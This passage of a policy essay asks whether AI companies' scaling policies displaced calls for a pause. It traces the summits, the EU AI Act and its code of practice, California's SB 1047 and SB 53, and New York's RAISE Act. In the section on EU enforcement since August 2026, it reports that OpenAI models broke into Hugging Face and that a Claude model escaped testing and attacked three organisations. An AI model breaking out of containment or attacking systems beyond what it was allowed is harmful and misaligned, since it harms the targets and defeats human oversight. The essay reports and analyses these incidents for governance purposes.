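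Companies also made two new promises, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026): to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Neither promise could oblige a company to hold back a model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI.

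### Why thresholds and a pause faded together

Summit hosts and ministers dropped thresholds within nine months of adopting them, and no government proposed a pause in their place. If thresholds had been holding a pause back, one would expect support for a pause to have grown then. Both ideas limit what companies may do, and both lost support because the priorities of the governments that led these meetings had shifted by 2025 to investment and fast adoption.

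The critics have two good replies. First, officials were most alarmed in 2023, and if scaling policies eased that alarm, it would not return just because the policies fell out of favor. The Paris summit would then have come too late to be evidence either way. Second, thresholds disappeared from summit texts, but companies went on publishing frameworks, and ministers who wanted reassurance could still find it in them. The phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" in the New Delhi declaration is weak evidence of that attitude.

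After these replies, the case for displacement depends mainly on Seoul, when the threshold approach was strongest. The table rates how realistic an option a halt was at each summit, and an unconditional pause scores low at all three.

| Summit | Unconditional pause | Conditional halt |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | No higher than "raised by outsiders" | Adopted, as a voluntary promise by 16 companies |
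| Paris, February 2025 | No higher than "raised by outsiders" | No new commitment; experts discuss thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No higher than "raised by outsiders" | Absent from the declaration and the new company commitments |

On the first test, the published record from Seoul contains no sign that ministers were considering a pause. The second test is easily met, because thresholds had been part of British policy since the previous autumn and were central to the summit. On the third, no minister or official in Seoul is on record as comparing thresholds with a pause. The closest statement is the British department's answer to Computer Weekly, which concerned mandatory safeguards.

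The fourth test is whether Seoul would have produced a pause without scaling policies. Ministers from 27 countries could agree only to look for thresholds, and left open what would follow from crossing one. Governments that hesitant were very unlikely to order companies to stop. Some of their difficulty was specific to thresholds, because a cap on the computing power used in training, which ControlAI wanted, can be enforced without measuring how dangerous a model is. A cap would have been easier to write down, but it would have required much more of the countries whose companies were training the largest models. In Paris one of those countries, the United States, objected to restricting development at all, and by then it had no threshold policy of its own to offer instead.

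## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

While the summits produced promises, the EU was finishing a law that binds any company putting AI on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. A legislator who wanted a pause had time to propose one as an amendment. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, eleven weeks after the March letter became public, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had settled its position in December 2022, before the letter.

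### What the negotiators fought over

Parliament at first wanted rules for every foundation model. In the talks of 24 October 2023 it accepted a tiered approach instead, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, most of which came from companies outside Europe, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* Under that plan, developers of "high-impact" models would have had to test them for weaknesses before release and have them audited afterwards, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. Developers that met both requirements would have been allowed to go ahead.

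In mid-November Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache, who was leading Parliament's work with Brando Benifei, named three unresolved subjects: police use of biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places; the division of enforcement between national and EU authorities; and foundation models, which he thought were the hardest (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). A pause was not among them. In the last hours of the December talks, the negotiators were still arguing about police powers (IAPP, *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*).

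Between June and December, no EU institution is on record as proposing a pause. The talks were private, so one member could have raised the idea without it being reported. A formal proposal from Parliament, the Council or the Commission would have been much harder to hide, because journalists were reporting on drafts, walkouts and position papers within days.

### Three governments propose self-regulation

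The dispute over foundation models nearly stopped the law from passing. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France and Germany asked the other negotiators to drop the planned rules, arguing that they would hurt European companies such as Mistral, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, told IAPP that on that day he would have put the law's chances of passing at 10% at most.

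France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper, dated 18 November in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and its limits. A new governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would face no penalties at first, and later only if they repeatedly broke the code. The governments tied their plan to principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn.

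They argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, also gave Reuters a commercial reason, saying Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology "if we want to play in the top AI ...".

On this view there is no reason to stop anyone from training a model, however capable, or to set capability thresholds. A model card describes a model's abilities without setting a level at which the developer must act, so the plan was much looser than the scaling policy Anthropic had published two months earlier. The reported text does not borrow from that policy.

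France, Germany and Italy were openly offering a voluntary scheme in place of regulation, the kind of substitution that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled for polluting industries. Verfassungsblog attributes the three governments' position to pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged them not to undermine the AI Act "by bowing to the tech industry's claims", as quoted in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). Self-regulation threatened to displace binding duties, but it could not displace a pause because no pause was under negotiation.

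Parliament held out. Benifei said on 15 November that leaving foundation models out of the text and delegating the details might unblock the talks, but that he did not want this. A further meeting on 27 November made no progress on the subject, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, its term for what the negotiators had called foundation models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that are specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer that crosses this threshold takes on more duties but may continue, whereas the cap on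 computing power that ControlAI wanted would have stopped it there. The Act also kept codes, in a smaller role, as a way for companies to show that they obey the law.

### Article 5: practices the EU bans

The Commission's original proposal banned four kinds of practice, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025): subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, some social scoring, and some live biometric identification by police. By the time the law passed, the list had doubled. The additions were:

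- predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile of them;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

These eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two more have applied since 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks any of the ten can be fined €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

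The legislators were therefore willing to ban some AI practices outright, and they added to the list as they worked on the Act. But each ban covers what someone sells an AI system for or does with it. None depends on how powerful the system is or forbids training one.

The two newest bans resemble a scaling policy in one respect: they require safeguards past a threshold. Under the amended law, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system that it intends to produce the banned material. If the material is only a foreseeable result of how the system works, the company may keep selling the system as long as it has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

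### Article 93: taking a model off the market

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The office has a series of powers, from mild to severe:

1. It can ask a company for documents and information. Under European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.
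2. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it.
3. Under Article 93, it can request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the company.

The European Commission may use the third power "where necessary and appropriate", which is a loose condition. Before it can demand measures that reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Article 93 does not attach that requirement to a withdrawal, so on a plain reading the Commission could order one for a breach of duty alone. It would have to persuade the EU's Court of Justice that such a severe step was appropriate, since the court can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act.

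Before requesting anything, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A company's voluntary promise in a scaling policy to hold a model back until certain safeguards are ready could become enforceable this way.

A company that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its side. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

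The main limit on these rules is Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption mostly covers training, which the March 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop.

### How the code of practice uses scaling policies

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but leaves the method open. The Commission appointed independent experts to set out the details in a code of practice, and published the code on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped with the pause letter, was one of the chairs who drafted the part on catastrophic dangers (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

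Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies may show compliance in other ways. Signing still has advantages. Developers can rely on the chapter to meet their legal duties, according to the European Commission (2025), which must also take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, signatories can still be found in breach, because the drafters wrote that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

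A signatory's main task is to write a "Safety and Security Framework", which is a scaling policy with a regulator reading it. In the framework, the company must:

- define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached;
- describe the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far;
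- explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for tests that miss something and safeguards that fail;
- say whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed, and if so how.

Most of this was in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The tiers work like its AI Safety Levels, and the margin serves the same purpose as its sixfold buffer in effective compute, though the drafters did not give a number. The last item is as weak as its counterpart in the Seoul commitments, since a company can answer no.

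The code differs from a company policy in what the regulator sees. A company must send the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, the company must also send the office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. It must review the framework at least once a year while the model is on the market, and sooner after a serious incident that suggests the model's risks are not acceptable. A signatory can still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but must tell the AI Office how and why.

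Measure 4.2, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the conditional halt. Signatories may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. They must then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before continuing.

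Measure 4.2 covers development as well as release. Unlike Anthropic's policy of February 2026, it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead, which makes it stricter. A signatory whose own policy includes such an exception would have to explain to the AI Office how this is compatible with the measure.

Still, the company decides what counts as acceptable. It may describe a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of giving a probability, so Campos's complaint about missing numbers also applies here. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification only if it has enough staff. In a statement that accompanied the code, the drafting chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and then listed what the Commission still had to do. They wanted 100 staff in the unit responsible for AI safety and complained that nobody there was assigned to monitor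 the frontier. They also expected hundreds of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It therefore could not use its legal power to withdraw a model at any time from 2023 to 2025.

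Its first test came after accidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin on 14 October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

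Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after getting its powers, the Commission was still using the mildest of them.

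Whether the Commission can go further depends on the research exemption, because both accidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the accidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law reaches that far. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes from its sandbox has left the laboratory, but nobody released it to gather data, so it is unclear whether this exception would help the Commission.

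If OpenAI had not paused its own training in August and September, the Commission would have had no clear power to make it.

### Whether scaling policies cost the EU a pause

By the end of 2025 the EU had adopted some version of every kind of halt except the one in the March letter.

| Kind of halt | How far it got in the EU |
|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | Raised by outsiders; twelve members of Parliament answered the letter without taking up the pause |
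| Conditional halt | Adopted in the code, for companies that sign |
| Permanent ban | Adopted in law for eight practices |
| Withdrawal power | Adopted in law, but unusable until August 2026 |

A pause was never a realistic option in the negotiations. The twelve members had set it aside in April 2023, five months before Anthropic published its policy, and no institution revived it. The negotiators moved to a tiered approach in October, a month after that policy appeared, so threshold language did reach the talks in time to matter. But the tiers determined which companies would have extra duties, and nobody is on record as using them to argue against a pause. The three governments that resisted the tiers wanted less regulation of powerful models, and they seem very unlikely to have agreed to stop the training of such models even without scaling policies.

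The Act's design also made a pause unlikely. Its purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, so it regulates products, and its research exemption leaves out most training. Legislators would have needed a different kind of law to order laboratories to stop. Politicians in Brussels later took up a proposal to "stop the clock", but it was meant to delay the Act's own requirements, not AI development. The Commission wanted to delay the duties for high-risk systems until companies had what they needed to comply, but the amending law of July 2026 set fixed delays instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

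Scaling policies might also have drawn supporters of a pause away from campaigning for one. Bengio spent nine months helping to write a code built around conditional halts, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, now publishes a guide to the code. But the institute launched its call to prohibit superintelligence three months after the code appeared, so its work on the code had not stopped it campaigning for a ban.

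Company policies probably made more difference to the content of the EU's rules. The Act required developers to reduce systemic risks but didn't specify who would decide when a risk was too high. The drafters could have asked the regulator to set the limits, which is closer to what Campos wanted, but they let each developer set its own, as companies were already doing. They mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", so they may not have been able to choose a stricter version. Christiano's prediction also fits the evidence, because the drafters might not have been able to write anything as specific as Measure 4.2 in nine months without existing policies to work from.

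## Frontier AI bills in California and New York

The EU's negotiators left training almost untouched, but California legislators spent most of 2024 on a bill that at first would have stopped some training runs before they began. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, less than five months after Anthropic's first scaling policy took effect. Neither SB 1047 nor the two bills that followed, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, proposed a general pause. All three required safeguards above set thresholds. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would also have legally required companies to halt under certain conditions, but none of those requirements survives.

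### SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it

Wiener's first text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and models of similar ability. The largest models of the day had probably used about 10^25, so it was aimed at the next generation. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer would have had to:

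1. decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one;
2. if it could not, protect the model's weights, build the ability to shut the model down fully, and write a safety and security protocol with specific tests and conditions for a shutdown;
3. "refrain from initiating training" if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use such capabilities to cause a critical harm;
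4. test the model after training and see whether it could now make the determination;
5. refrain from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes on its own, and threats of similar severity. The Attorney General had to sue if he had reasonable cause to think a developer was breaking the law. A court could order a full shutdown, and could order the model's weights deleted if harm had occurred or there was an imminent threat.

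The third duty is the closest any of these bills came to the March 2023 letter, because it applied before training. But the halt was conditional, and a developer could start training if it judged the risk reasonable.

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a company has to train a model in order to test it, so requiring a safety finding before training "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could make the finding. The committee expected that most developers could not, and said they could then train anyway once they had the required protections in place. The committee was right about the finding, but its answer did not address the bill's strictest clause, a separate duty not to start training while an unreasonable risk remained.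 The committee's own summary of the bill lists that duty.

The same analysis quotes the Future of Life Institute's letter at length, including its request that governments impose a moratorium. The committee used the letter to show that experts were alarmed, then discussed the bill's guardrails but not a moratorium.

### How the halt on training disappeared

In April 2024 Wiener made the safety determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption" (California Legislature, *SB 1047*, 2024). The amended bill allowed the Attorney General to sue but no longer required it, replacing "shall" with "may". The bill kept its bar on training, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1.

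In June, when the bill reached the Assembly, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) published amendments that removed the bar on training dangerous models and left a general duty to take reasonable measures against unreasonable risks. The committee explained its other main amendments but gave no reason for this one. It may have been responding to the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 complaint, which it quoted when explaining why it was abolishing the exemption. It also said that the bill "does not ban" AI above a certain compute threshold. Four weeks earlier, 16 companies had volunteered in Seoul for something similar to the deleted duty.

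The committee worried that "refrain" might only require developers to try their best, so it tightened the rule to say that a developer "shall not" release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. The committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime, though requiring a certificate before release would have had much the same effect.

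By late August legislators had weakened the bill again. They replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, which would report failings but not block a release. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a dangerous model, instead of giving the "reasonable assurance" required in the June text. The bill had banned releasing a model that "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and now banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" do so. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate gave its final approval on 29 August.

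### What was left, and where it came from

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It also covered models made by extensively retraining one of those.

Much of the bill was a scaling policy with legal force. Before training, a developer would have had to publish a protocol that set out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a "full shutdown", which by then included stopping training. Because the developer would have had to implement the protocol as written, any promise in it to stop training would have become a legal duty. But the developer would have chosen the conditions itself, as Anthropic had in 2023.

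The bill went further than company policies in four ways:

- The ban on release did not depend on the company's own thresholds. A developer could follow its protocol perfectly and still break the law if a court found that the remaining risk was unreasonable.
- The ban covered use inside the company for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A developer could not keep a dangerous model off the market and put it to work on its own research.
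- Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and employees could take concerns to the state without retaliation.
- The Attorney General could ask a court for an order against a developer.

The final text of the bill gave courts broader power in one respect than the first version. The February version allowed an injunction only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. By August, legislators had removed that limit from injunctions and applied it to most fines instead. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a judge to block a release before anyone was hurt, and presumably to stop a training run that a company had begun without a protocol.

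### How companies argued

Supporters of the bill cited the companies' promises as evidence that it was reasonable. The Senate committee pointed out that the companies the bill would regulate had already committed to similar safeguards at the White House in 2023. The Assembly committee wrote that the risk assessments resembled procedures developers "already claim to implement". Wiener called the bill a commonsense measure to codify the companies' commitments, according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Hubinger had predicted in 2023 that company policies would be used this way.

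Anthropic cited its own scaling policy to argue for a less prescriptive bill. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's protocols were broadly similar in spirit to its policy and to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It supported requiring every frontier developer to publish such a policy, but said that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it", because nobody yet knew which practices worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that a state agency that fixed the rules too early might lock in bad ones.

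Anthropic proposed that the state act before a disaster only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, if it made false statements about one, or if there was an imminent and catastrophic risk to the public. After a disaster, a company whose protocol had fallen short would share the liability, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. It also asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have overseen developers, and to give companies 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

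Anthropic did not ask in its letter for the ban on release to be deleted. But the limits it proposed on enforcement would have left the ban with little force, because the state could not have acted on an unreasonable risk until the danger was imminent. This is the clearest case in the American record of a company using its scaling policy as a reason for weaker law. Anthropic argued from experience, though, and did not claim that voluntary policies made law unnecessary. It wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks by themselves.

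Legislators accepted part of this. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and moved some of its powers to another agency, but kept the 72-hour deadline. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin credited the changes to conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill.

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm, which he said could lead to overreach. He also said transparency alone was not enough, because companies could then declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

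OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a federal framework would keep America ahead of rivals such as China, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision. Several members of Congress had also objected. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in a letter to the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had improved the bill, but saw substantial problems in its basic design.

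### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, giving three main reasons (Newsom, 2024). He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. And he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against curtailing innovation.

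Newsom's argument about high-risk settings resembles the one France, Germany and Italy had made against the EU's rules, though he did not take it as far. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols and clear consequences for bad actors.

Newsom's veto message does not mention company scaling policies, the ban on release, the Attorney General's powers or a pause. It does cite the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the companies' promises admirable but said that such commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

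Newsom feared that a law would falsely reassure the public, much as the critics had feared that company policies would falsely reassure officials. California had only the company policies until he signed another bill a year later.

### SB 53: publishing without a ban

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In between, a working group that Newsom had set up recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Anthropic endorsed the bill because it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

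SB 53 kept the parts of SB 1047 that required companies to disclose their safety practices. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and secures its model weights, as well as a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

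Wiener left several parts of SB 1047 out of SB 53, including the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the requirement that developers be able to fully shut down their models, the yearly outside audits, and the checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm.

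Under SB 53, a company must comply with its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to hold a model back under certain conditions, that promise can have some legal force, because the company can be fined for breaking it. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, a month after the law took effect.

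SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks but does not dictate their content, penalizes false statements, and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. This is close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Legislators also left out liability after a disaster, which made the law less strict than Anthropic had requested. Amodei had warned Newsom about a law that relied on transparency alone, but a year later Anthropic endorsed a law that came close to doing so.

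Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 selects companies by the computing power and money behind their models, and leaves out the smaller, specialised models he had worried about. If he could accept that approach in 2025, it probably did not decide the veto in 2024. The working group's advice may have changed his mind, since he had asked for evidence, or he may have objected more to what SB 1047 required of the largest companies than to which companies it covered.

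### The RAISE Act: a ban passed and then removed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, while some members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to write and publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours.

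The June text also barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. This clause, the strongest to survive from SB 1047, did not restrict training. The Attorney General could enforce it by seeking a court order and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

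Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments, which they passed in early 2026, replaced most of the June text with language close to SB 53 and removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, created an oversight office in its financial regulator and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul presented the law as building on California's to create a shared standard.

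| Text | State bars dangerous training | State bars dangerous releases |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024, then vetoed | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | No | Yes |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | No | No |
| RAISE Act after amendment, 2026 | No | No |

### Did company policies weaken the bills?

In California, an unconditional pause was recorded in an official text, because both committees quoted the 2023 letter in their analyses. It was not politically live, because the committees treated the letter as a warning and no legislator took up the moratorium it asked for. Conditional halts got much further. Legislators drafted one on training and one on release, and both states' legislatures passed the one on release.

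The bills clearly meet the second test, whether threshold language came first, because they were written in that language. Company policies probably helped Wiener get as far as he did. They gave him a model for the protocols and let the committees argue that the industry could accept them.

Critics could also use the order of events to argue that the threshold approach had drawn in the people who wanted a pause. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 and asked for independent audits and a broader definition of critical harm. Bengio called the bill "a major step" towards the requirements he had recommended. The committee's account of their views does not show either asking for a moratorium at the hearings. But supporting a bill that had a Senate sponsor was a better use of their time than seeking a state moratorium that had none.

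The link between company policies and the weakening of the bills is stronger for some clauses than for others. The Assembly gave no reason for dropping the bar on training, and the only related complaint on record was that companies could not test a model they had not trained. Anthropic used its scaling policy to argue that the state should not enforce the content of protocols. Legislators conceded part of this, but the ban on release stayed in the bill until Newsom vetoed it, citing other reasons. The link is strongest in 2025, when both states settled on laws requiring companies to publish frameworks of the kind they were already writing. In New York, that law replaced a ban the legislature had passed.

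The bans probably would not have survived even without company policies. OpenAI's objections about China and federal law would have applied to any enforceable state rule, as would Newsom's stated reasons for his veto. The company frameworks made it easier for both governors to find a milder law they could sign. Without the frameworks, Newsom might have faced another bill in 2025 with a ban on release, like the one he had already vetoed.

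## Federal AI policy in the United States

In July 2023, two months after senators briefly discussed a pause at a hearing, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The March letter had called for a six-month pause on training models above almost the same threshold. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies instead promised to test these models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-copying, to guard unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on what the models could do. They did not promise to withhold a model if a test went badly.

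The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House still presented the commitments as a step to take while it moved "urgently on regulatory action" (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). The administration therefore meant the commitments to lead to rules rather than replace them, and it did not present them as a substitute for a pause.

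### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 made some reporting compulsory. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report:

- any training they had under way or planned, and how they protected it from attackers;
- who owned the model weights and how they guarded them;
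- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and what they had done in response.

Until the department wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

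Section 4.2 gave the government no power to refuse, delay or stop a training run. A company could report that its model had failed every test and carry on. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence, and the stated aim was the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI. That would have been an awkward basis for ordering companies to stop.

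The order set a threshold, but unlike a scaling policy, it did not take safeguards into account. A model that could pose a serious risk to security counted as "dual-use" even if its developer had added safeguards, and the only consequence was a reporting requirement.

Still, the reports would have helped a government that later wanted a pause, because officials would have known who was planning large training runs and where the big clusters were. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. Cory Booker had told the May hearing that nobody could enforce a pause, and both kinds of report would have provided some of the information an enforcer would need.

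### Licensing and review proposals in Congress

Senators wrote stricter plans than the White House did. Two were outlines and two were bills, and none became law.

| Proposal | Who could stop what | When | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | An oversight body could presumably refuse a developer a licence | Not specified | Published outline |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | A federal body could refuse to license a release | Before release | Published outline, later a bill |
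| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | A Commerce Department official could prohibit a release | After a review of up to 90 days | Referred to committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | A developer that refused testing could not release its model | Before release | Referred to committee |

Josh Hawley, who had asked about a moratorium in May, joined Richard Blumenthal in September to propose licensing instead. Under their plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would register with an independent body. To get a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The plan was tougher than Sam Altman's, since the senators named GPT-4 as an example of a covered model and he had not wanted licensing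 for models of that power. They did not specify whether a company would need the licence before training or only before release, or what would happen to a company that lost its licence.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, eleven days before Anthropic's scaling policy took effect. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill.

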